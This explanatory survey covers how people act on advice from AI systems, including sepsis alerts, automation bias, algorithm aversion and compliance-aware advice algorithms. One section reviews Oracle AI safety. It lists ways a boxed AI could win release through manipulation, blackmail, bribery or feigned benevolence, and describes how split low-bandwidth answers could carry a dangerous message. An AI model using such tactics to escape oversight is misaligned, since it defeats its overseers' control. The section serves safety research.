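# Human intermediaries as the actuators of advisory AI systems

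## How an AI system that only gives advice comes to act

An advisory AI system is one whose output has effects only when a person acts on it. Examples include software that estimates a patient's risk of infection or scores job applicants, and a chat assistant asked for driving directions. These programs cannot inject a drug, invite a candidate to an interview or turn a steering wheel, so a person has to do it. That person is the intermediary, who may carry the advice out, change it or refuse it. The intermediary's decision can therefore keep good advice from helping or bad advice from doing harm.

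### One alert on a hospital ward

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection, and patients do better the sooner someone catches it. Suchi Saria and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built software called the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) to help catch it early. TREWS combines a patient's medical history with current symptoms and laboratory results (World Economic Forum, 2022), and it tracks the patient from arrival to discharge.

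The path begins with the question of whether a patient is developing sepsis. The hospital posed that question for every patient when it installed the software, so nobody on the ward has to type it in. The advice appears as a flag on a clinician's screen, with a summary of the reasons and a suggested treatment, such as starting antibiotics. A doctor then uses their own judgement, examining the patient and weighing the flag against things the record may not hold, perhaps a fever with a more ordinary cause. The act is an order for antibiotics or another test, or a decision to wait. The outcome is that the patient recovers or gets worse. New laboratory results provide feedback by entering the record that TREWS reads, so its next estimate already reflects what the doctor did.

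This kind of feedback is hard to interpret because a patient saved from sepsis by early antibiotics can leave much the same record as one who was never going to develop it. Anyone who later uses those records to judge or retrain the software has to work out which alerts were false and which led to treatment that prevented sepsis.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TREWS in May 2026. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. This figure reflects the alert and the response together. It may also slightly overstate the software's benefit, since clinicians who responded could have had more time, or patients whose illness was more obvious. Saria acknowledged in Healthcare Brew's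 *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* that the company can produce outcomes only "when clinicians trust the system and act on it".

### Where the comparison with an actuator fails

In control engineering, an actuator is the part that turns a signal into physical action, such as the electric motor that bends a robot's elbow or the hydraulic cylinder that lifts a digger's arm. The signal carries very little energy, and the actuator draws on a separate supply to do the work. A doctor who acts on an alert fills a similar role. The alert is only text on a screen, and the doctor supplies the physical action and the authority to prescribe.

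Engineers also distinguish open-loop control, where the controller sends a command and gets no feedback on whether the motion happened, from closed-loop control, where a sensor provides that feedback. Much advice is open-loop. For example, a chat assistant that suggests a route usually gets no signal about whether the driver took it.

Unlike a motor, a person can refuse a command. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) let participants choose among AI advisers for new tasks or decline AI help altogether. They declined significantly more often when the AI would take the action for them than when it would only advise on the same task. Some people, it seems, will accept an AI's help only if they take the final action themselves.

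People also reinterpret the advice they receive. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave every participant in a pension experiment a non-binding AI recommendation on how to invest. Participants followed it partially and selectively, which would make them unreliable actuators by engineering standards. The advice changed how much risk they took and what kind, but did not detectably improve their returns for that risk. The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have treated a person's advice differently. It does show that a person can end up with a portfolio that neither they nor the system would have picked alone.

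Advice can change behaviour even when nobody follows it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who sees a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead, and chooses their own route instead. Oberman leaves this response out of the paper's formal model of how an adviser's influence can grow with use. That is an awkward omission from any account of advice, because intelligent people often respond this way.

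A human intermediary, unlike a mechanical actuator such as a valve, can be held responsible for the outcome. In a worked example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, a hiring manager receives a suitability score for each applicant and may ignore it. The manager remains responsible for evaluating the applicants and for keeping the process lawful. The prospect of blame can lead an intermediary to check the score carefully, but it can also lead them to follow the score because "the system recommended it" is a decent excuse.

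### How much the intermediary can see

The doctor in the sepsis case can see the patient, the chart and the reasons behind the flag, which is nearly everything that bears on the decision. American regulation relies on this kind of access. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program for health professionals can stay outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets four conditions, two of which concern the intermediary. The program must support the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation.

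A doctor needs time to review a program's advice as much as access to the information behind it. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from routine data, but it does intend to enforce them if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The inputs can be identical, but the doctor has less time to review the urgent prediction. A sepsis alert looks like the urgent kind, so a doctor who could in principle review the whole case may in practice have time to see only the alert.

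Human intermediaries differ in how much they know about the plan they help carry out. The hiring manager is somewhere in the middle, with a score, an application and procedures written by another department. At the far end is a hired worker who receives one instruction, such as to photograph a building, and knows nothing of the plan it serves. This worker can refuse the errand but cannot judge the plan. Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people for errands through a marketplace that *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined.

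AI agents that act directly need no intermediary for most of what they do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the usual definition of an agent in robotics and related fields as a system with perception, independent decision-making and actuation, "physical or epistemic". An agent that edits a file or sends an email acts through software. An advisory system perceives and, in a sense, decides, but relies on a person for actuation. This distinction is less clear if epistemic actuation includes changing what someone believes, because an advisory system then acts whenever its advice changes a belief.

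The same system often both acts directly and advises a person who acts. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes agents that stop to ask a person to provide credentials, do something physical, or approve an irreversible action. The agent is then an adviser, and the person is its intermediary. The survey warns that these people get used to the requests and may rubber-stamp a recommendation that the agent framed confidently. Whether a product is called an "agent" or an "assistant" therefore reveals little about which role it plays. It is more useful to ask, for each step, whether a person must act or give approval before it takes effect.

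### An AI that only answers questions

The idea of making a powerful AI safe by confining it to advice predates today's assistants. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They called such a system an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. They were concerned about future systems much more intelligent than people, whose goals might have flaws that nobody had managed to correct.

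The safety argument for advisory AI is that a system can do harm only through its effects on the world. If it has no actuators, meaning robot bodies, network access and anything else it could control directly, and has only a single channel for answers, every remaining effect has to pass through a person who could have declined. So even a system with bad goals can do no harm without human consent. The argument is attractive because engineers would only need to control the machine's output, not understand its inner workings.

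The option to decline an AI's advice protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to and the AI has not manipulated them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Drawing on their paper, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists ways an oracle could get out of its box: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. It also mentions informal role-plays in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle's player won release surprisingly often. These games are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against the idea that a supervisor who intends to say no will reliably do so. Oberman describes the same worry in engineering terms, saying that a persuasive oracle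 does have an actuator.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs to deal with this, and they assumed the worst case: an arbitrarily intelligent system that maximises its reward, at least one possible answer that would lead to its release, and the highest possible reward for release. Under these assumptions, a system free to give any answer will give one that leads to its release.

The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because it can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs and no human ever sees the answer. An automated process then waits until the true value is known, compares it with the answer and gives a reward. Otherwise, the system shuts down with zero reward, and people read its answer afterwards. In symbols, the reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and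 I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as one that penalises squared error, whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

The same method works for forecasts that make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors reacted to its forecasts. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the figure forecast. A company that would have made 6 if left alone would therefore make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, because that forecast would raise the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. In the experiment,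 its error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but stayed above zero when they were published. The drawback of the design is that people read an accurate forecast of what would have happened if they hadn't seen it. The automated scorer also has to resist tampering, and somebody has to find out the truth in the erased cases. For example, an answer about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased.

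The low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but restricts the system to a fixed list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, which at the extreme is just "yes" and "no". The restriction is meant to prevent the system from sending a message rich enough to persuade someone or to carry something harmful, but it limits only one answer at a time. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for half the answer each. Unless they can verify the first half before requesting the second, the two systems can deliver a dangerous message in two harmless-looking pieces. For the same reason, the reward must cover a single answer and not a long series. A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions, since naming one stock as next week's winner may be enough to make investors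 buy it.

Both designs rule out most of what people do with a chat assistant. *Contest*, a later call for good oracle questions, concedes that users can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. A deeper difficulty is that a reward scheme only describes what a system gets in training, and the trained system may not be indifferent to readers in the intended way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they make a system blind to the consequences of its answers. Such blindness is unlikely to arise by default, according to the paper, and its proponents did not know how to train for it.

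### Errors that need no manipulation

The two oracle designs guard against an adviser that gains from steering its reader. An adviser with no such incentive can still be wrong, and the person may not notice. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cue as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking" and so stop looking for information themselves.

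A commission error is acting on wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so accuracy may not drop by the same amount in a clinic.

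An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* reports a study of cancer specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts. When the software failed to detect an irregularity, a significant number of them failed to act on it. With ambiguous images, some took the lack of a prompt as grounds for not calling the patient back. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, attributes this to clinicians treating the absence of an alert as active reassurance. Omission errors are probably harder to catch than errors caused by wrong suggestions, which at least leave something on the screen to disagree with.

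According to the FDA, urgency makes automation bias worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. Sepsis alerts create this time pressure, but users may also come to trust them too little. *Deciding with the machine* sketches a scene of each problem. In the first, a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". In the second, a ward nurse dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex after weeks of false positives, so even a correct alert has no effect.

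## How people decide whether to follow a machine's advice

Psychologists have found in laboratory experiments that people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. Much of the early work used warning systems and statistical formulas that no one would call AI today, but later researchers kept its measures and many of its questions.

### An imperfect aid in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The following details come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, which appears to describe the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the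 map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were, so they could catch any error by glancing at the instruments.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students guessed on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so the errors did not come from overestimating it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up, Skitka gave some students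 a co-pilot to share the monitoring, but this did not change the rate of either kind of error.

The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the scores were 83.03 and 71.85. By subtraction, aided students scored 5.64 on the twelve events that it got wrong, and unaided students 11.83. Students with the aid therefore gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six, a new kind of failure that the total score hides. The participants were students earning course credit, and twelve faults in 67 minutes is a lot, so the rates are weak evidence about airline pilots.

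### Aversion and appreciation

Fifteen years later the worry had reversed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which a total of 2,367 participants bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model. In the first study, 361 people predicted from application files how well business students would do. Some first saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, and others did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Two of the other studies had participants rank American states by number of airline passengers, and one replaced the participant's own forecasts with a stranger's.

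The model was more accurate than people in every study, with people's errors 15–29% larger in forecasts about business students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model beat the human, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on the model. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not make participants comparably less likely to choose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The effect was weaker in one airline study, where it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win, but it appeared again in a repeat with 1,036 participants.

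A choice between two forecasters cannot show how far someone moves towards advice. For that, psychologists ask for an estimate, give the advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163, and settles on 149. They have moved 6 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.30. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess, because the denominator is nearly zero, so researchers usually cap extreme values. People typically move 30–35% of the way toward a human adviser's estimate, though they would usually be more accurate if they moved halfway.

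In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure to compare how much people rely on advice from algorithms and from other people. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the true weight. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The preference for the algorithm also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

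The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants chose the model more often than the human if they had not yet seen either perform. So people may be willing to use an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

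People's prior beliefs about whether a human or an AI does a task better explain more of the variation in how they use advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues gave more than 1,100 people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. For spotting sarcasm, 80% of participants expected people to do better than an AI, and participants changed their answers more often when the advice had the human label. On three other tasks, such as dating a painting, about two-thirds expected the AI to do better, and the AI label had more effect. Once people had decided to change an answer, they moved about equally far under either label. An average weight of 0.40 on advice can therefore mean that everyone moves 40% of the way towards it, or that four people in ten adopt it fully and six ignore it. For a doctor who must either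 order a drug or not, the decision to use the advice at all matters most.

Larger reviews also find that the setting matters. Qin, Zhou and colleagues pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025). According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight average aversion among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it varied strongly with context, so the average is of little use for predicting how a particular nurse will respond to an alert.

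### When rejecting advice takes more work

Attitudes only partly explain whether people follow a machine's advice, because disagreeing also takes effort. Checking a recommendation before acting on it takes time, and rejecting it can create more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work after rejection in an experiment with 2,784 online workers, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites.

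Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and planted the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right ones.

Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures and let more wrong ones through. Beck and colleagues stress this result in their abstract, but these workers also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%. That small advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work seems to have made people accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. Whether that does harm depends on how often the suggestions are wrong and how serious a missed error is.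 In this experiment, four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher error rate than in most working systems.

Promising a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which looks at odds with Dietvorst's results. The likely reason is that Beck's participants, unlike Dietvorst's, did not see the true answers, so an error could lower their trust in the machine only if they noticed it themselves.

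Among workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the more sceptical caught more errors and scored higher. Knowledge also mattered, since workers caught 82% of simple digit errors but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

Testing online workers may exaggerate the problem, because they have little reason to care about emissions tables. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Experts can still be susceptible, though, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment were. Trials with clinicians are a better test than either kind of laboratory study.

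### Pairs compared with the better partner

A person can use a machine's advice in a way that seems sensible to them and still do worse than the machine would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured a human alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone.

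Human-AI pairs did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger one (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, participants used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept everything it suggested. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, human review works worst on tasks where the AI most outperforms people.

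The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner working alone at choosing between fixed options (−0.27), which is what people do with most advisory systems. They did somewhat better at creating content (0.19), but that gain was not distinguishable from zero.

In October 2026, the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents search the literature and extract the numbers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner. The second figure is based on the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is poor evidence that people have become worse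 at working with AI.

The benchmark behind these numbers is slightly too high because it uses the higher of the two partners' noisy scores. The researchers checked the AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably tested models that newer ones have surpassed. If the AI's lead has grown, the 2024 pattern suggests that people who keep the final say will now lose more accuracy by overriding it. That alone doesn't justify removing them, because the experiments measured task performance and not whether anyone could be held accountable for the decision.

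### Why rare errors get through

On a yes/no question, a person and an advisory system can become more accurate together even as the person's check on the system weakens. To see how, let a be the probability that the system is right. Let f1 and f2 be the person's compliance rates, which are the probabilities that they follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

The pair can reach the right answer in two ways. Either the system is right and the person follows it, or the system is wrong and the person rejects it, which leaves only the correct answer. Adding the two probabilities gives:

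probability that the pair is right = a·f1 + (1 − a)(1 − f2)

In an invented example, an older system has a = 0.90, f1 = 0.95 and f2 = 0.70, so the pair is right with probability 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885. A newer system has a = 0.98, and its users have come to trust it more, so f1 = 0.98 and f2 = 0.90. With the newer system, the pair is right with probability 0.9604 + 0.0020, or about 0.962. Over 10,000 cases, these probabilities give the following results.

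| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations the person rejects | 300 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations the person follows | 700 | 180 |
| Right recommendations the person rejects | 450 | 196 |
| Total errors by the pair | 1,150 | 376 |

The newer pair makes about a third as many errors as the older one, so any manager would prefer it. But the person in the newer pair stops only one in ten of the machine's wrong recommendations, compared with three in ten for the person in the older pair.

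Both pairs are also less accurate than their systems would be alone. A person improves on the system's accuracy only if (1 − f2)/(1 − f1) is greater than a/(1 − a). With the older system, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but they are only six times as likely. With the newer one, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely, but they are only five times as likely. At 98% accuracy, even someone who caught every error would lower overall accuracy if they rejected more than about 2% of the right advice.

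The same arithmetic applies to Skitka's simulator, although its tasks were not strictly yes/no. The aid handled 88% of events correctly. Students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of those events and 47% of the others, or 88.7% overall, which is almost exactly the aid's own score.

Deferring to an accurate system can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the system's, an assumption that is more plausible if the reviewer decides before seeing the system's advice. When the two disagree, a system that is 90% accurate is right 69% of the time, and one that is 98% accurate is right 92% of the time. Without strong evidence about the case at hand, such as a gauge in the red, a reviewer who wanted to be right as often as possible would always defer, and so would never catch an error. The students in Skitka's study had such evidence on the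 screen, but most still followed the aid more often than not when it was wrong.

Checking a machine's advice for errors is tedious when errors are rare. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches any mistake present. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If one in fifty is wrong, it takes more than four hours. Few people will stay alert that long to find one error, particularly if their employer counts the cases they complete.

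The weaker check may not reduce accuracy in ordinary conditions. When a system is right more than about 87% of the time, the newer system's trusting users (f1 = 0.98, f2 = 0.90) reach more right answers than the older system's cautious users, because they reject less good advice. The danger is that the system gets worse without its users noticing, perhaps after a faulty update or a change in the patients it is used for. If its accuracy fell to 70%, the trusting users would be right 71.6% of the time and the cautious ones 75.5%. The calculation also treats every error as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when one missed infection can matter more than several unnecessary tests.

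A hospital would struggle to notice if its staff began catching fewer of an advisory system's errors. If it audited 1,000 cases from a system that is 98% accurate, it would expect to find only 20 wrong recommendations. If staff had caught two of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, a range that includes the rates for both the cautious users and the trusting ones.

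## Choosing what to advise when people follow only some of it

If people follow only some of a system's advice, the plan that would be best if followed fully can be the wrong one to recommend. Suppose a system can recommend one of two plans. Plan A has two steps and is worth 1 if the person does both, but 0.2 otherwise. Plan B has one step and is worth 0.7 if the person does it and 0.4 if they don't. The person follows each step independently with probability θ, their compliance rate.

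Both steps of Plan A happen with probability θ², so the average values are:

value of recommending A = θ² × 1 + (1 − θ²) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8θ²

value of recommending B = θ × 0.7 + (1 − θ) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.3θ

| Compliance rate | Recommending A | Recommending B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The two values are equal when 0.8θ² − 0.3θ − 0.2 = 0, which gives θ ≈ 0.72. Plan A is better above that rate and Plan B below it. A system designed for perfect compliance would recommend Plan A to everyone, including people who follow only half of its advice.

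The answer also depends on whether people tend to skip the steps together. Someone who trusts or rejects a plan as a whole will do both steps or neither, so A is worth 0.2 + 0.8θ and is the better advice when θ is above just 0.4. Independence is more plausible when different people carry out the steps.

Basing advice on the average rate at which people follow it can also give worse results. If half of a hospital's staff follow 90% of steps and half follow 50%, the average is 70%. Plan B is the better choice at that rate, and recommending it to everyone yields 0.61. Recommending A to the first group and B to the second yields 0.70. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that tailors its recommendations to each person. It estimates the person's chance of accepting a recommendation, accounts for the effort of reconciling it with their own view, and withholds advice that would add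 no value.

### When one decision leads to the next

Advice often concerns a series of decisions, each of which changes the options for the next. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards earned along the way. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the best policy earns the highest total reward on average.

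*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) adds a person to this process. At each state, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. In the paper's smallest example, the person's usual route is worth 0.50. A better route is worth 0.55, but it passes through an unfamiliar stage where the person would make a serious mistake out of habit, as a doctor might with a new treatment. Someone who follows the advice to take the better route but ignores the advice at that stage ends up worse off than someone who ignores both.

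If each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier, the advice is worth 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95), where θ is the compliance rate. It therefore does harm at any rate between 0 and 95%, and does the most at about 48%, where the value falls to 0.27.

Even when doctors follow only some recommendations, the best treatment is still the best one to recommend if patients arrive one at a time, no decision affects the next, and doctors follow every recommendation equally often. If compliance varies with the recommendation, a worse treatment can be the better recommendation. Suppose doctors would accept a treatment worth 1 only 30% of the time but one worth 0.8 60% of the time, and otherwise give the usual treatment, worth 0.4. Recommending the first yields 0.58 on average, and recommending the second yields 0.64.

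The adviser also needs to know what people do when they ignore its advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated drug dosing for a patient. Advice designed for full compliance lost up to 6.52% of the achievable value if the prescriber habitually gave low doses, but almost nothing if the prescriber habitually gave high ones. In a machine-maintenance simulation where the operator habitually made no repairs, the loss reached 13.34%, although the advice needed no adjustment at compliance rates of 88% or more.

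In practice nobody knows θ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that an adviser who wants the best worst-case outcome should plan for the lowest plausible rate. If the plausible range in the two-plan example is 65% to 85%, the adviser should recommend B. If the true rate is 85%, B does 0.12 worse than the other plan would.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field study by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses. Packers there often overrode the software's choice of box, so the researchers changed the recommendation for orders that packers were more likely than not to override. Non-compliance fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

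### Learning which advice people follow

A system can also learn compliance rates from experience. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives each combination of state s and recommended action a its own compliance rate, θ(s, a), and lets the system stay silent, an option called "defer". If the system defers, the person acts on habit. If it recommends an action, the person takes it with probability θ(s, a) and otherwise picks among the remaining actions in their usual proportions.

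Suppose a driver at a junction usually turns left 50% of the time, goes straight 30% and turns right 20%. The system recommends turning right, and the compliance rate for that advice is 60%. The driver now turns right 60% of the time. The other 40% is split between left and straight in their usual ratio of 5 to 3, so the driver turns left 25% of the time and goes straight 15%.

For the system, choosing what to advise is a new Markov decision process in which the actions are pieces of advice. The person becomes part of the environment, much like an unreliable actuator in an engineer's model.

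Chen and colleagues' first algorithm, UCB-AD, is given a model of the environment and of the person's habitual behavior, but not how often the person complies. It first computes the best advice for someone who always complies. After each run, it lowers its compliance estimates to fit the refusals observed so far, but keeps them at the high end of what the data allow. If the person complies less often than estimated, giving the advice produces refusals that correct the estimate.

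This optimism works because greater compliance never makes the best achievable result worse, provided that recommending an action doesn't make a person less likely to take it. The system could always reproduce the effect of lower compliance by sometimes giving no advice.

With high probability, the number of runs in which UCB-AD's advice falls more than ε short of the best is at most of the order of H²S²A/ε², where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bound for a comparable general-purpose method has an extra factor of H. These are worst-case limits. For the main test, a version of the game *Flappy Bird* with 140 states, three actions and about 20 steps, the expression comes to about 24 million runs even with ε at 1, its largest allowed value. UCB-AD learned faster than the general-purpose algorithm in the simulations, but the bound does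 not guarantee that it would learn from a realistic number of encounters with one doctor.

A second algorithm, RFE-β, requires no prior information about the world or the person. It first explores, then computes advice for any penalty β that the user sets for each interruption. The system gives advice only if doing so, and advising well from then on, is worth at least β more than giving no advice for the rest of the run. Users can instead limit the number of pieces of advice, for example to three per run.

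In the game, a bird has to collect stars and avoid walls. With β at 0.3, a player who chased stars received almost all of its advice in the parts with walls, while a cautious player received most of its advice in the parts with stars. All the players were simulated, had fixed habits, and followed most advice 90% of the time.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, only about 28–40% of the difference between the AI's pension recommendations showed up in participants' final portfolios. Nearly a fifth of participants changed nothing, and the others moved partway toward the advice while also making unrelated changes. A single probability of following or refusing advice cannot describe these responses.

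*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more flexible model that gives a probability to every action a person might take after a recommendation. For instance, a household told to set the thermostat to 19 degrees might choose 20. The paper also protects the compliance records, which is sensible because such a system collects data on who follows its advice.

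### Learning when to stay silent

How often people follow advice may depend on how often the system gives it. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* with 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated the probability that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. The workers first made an estimate alone, and some then saw an algorithm's risk score and could revise their estimate.

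Noti and Chen trained a separate program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to decide when to show the score. The program used the case, the score and the worker's first estimate, and showed the score if it was likely to be more accurate than that estimate. Other groups saw the score always, never, at random, or only when it was in fact more accurate, which is possible only with hindsight. The accuracy measure below is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 30% for a defendant who kept the terms gets 0.91.

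| When workers saw the score | Accuracy | Workers who differed from the score and then adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program chose | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| When it was more accurate (hindsight) | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The program showed the score in 37% of cases and made the right choice about 74% of the time. Its gain over constant advice was statistically significant but small, and the algorithm alone did better on this measure, at about 0.80. Selective advice also changed the kind of errors workers made. If any estimate above 30% counts as high risk, workers with selective advice wrongly flagged 22.9% of defendants who kept the terms, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they missed 51.4% of those who broke the terms, compared with 41.8%. Whether a court should prefer selective advice depends on how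 it weighs the two kinds of error.

Even workers who saw the score on randomly chosen cases accepted its advice at more than twice the rate of workers who always saw it. Within the random group, workers who happened to see the score less often also tended to follow it more, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". The correlation was modest (−0.23), and the experiment could not isolate what caused the difference in acceptance between groups.

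*When not to help* (2025) builds this effect into a simulation in which too much advice makes people disengage. Well-timed advice led to 91% correct decisions, constant advice to 85% and no advice to 77%. Because the simulation assumes the effect, it shows how much timing could matter but adds no evidence that the effect exists.

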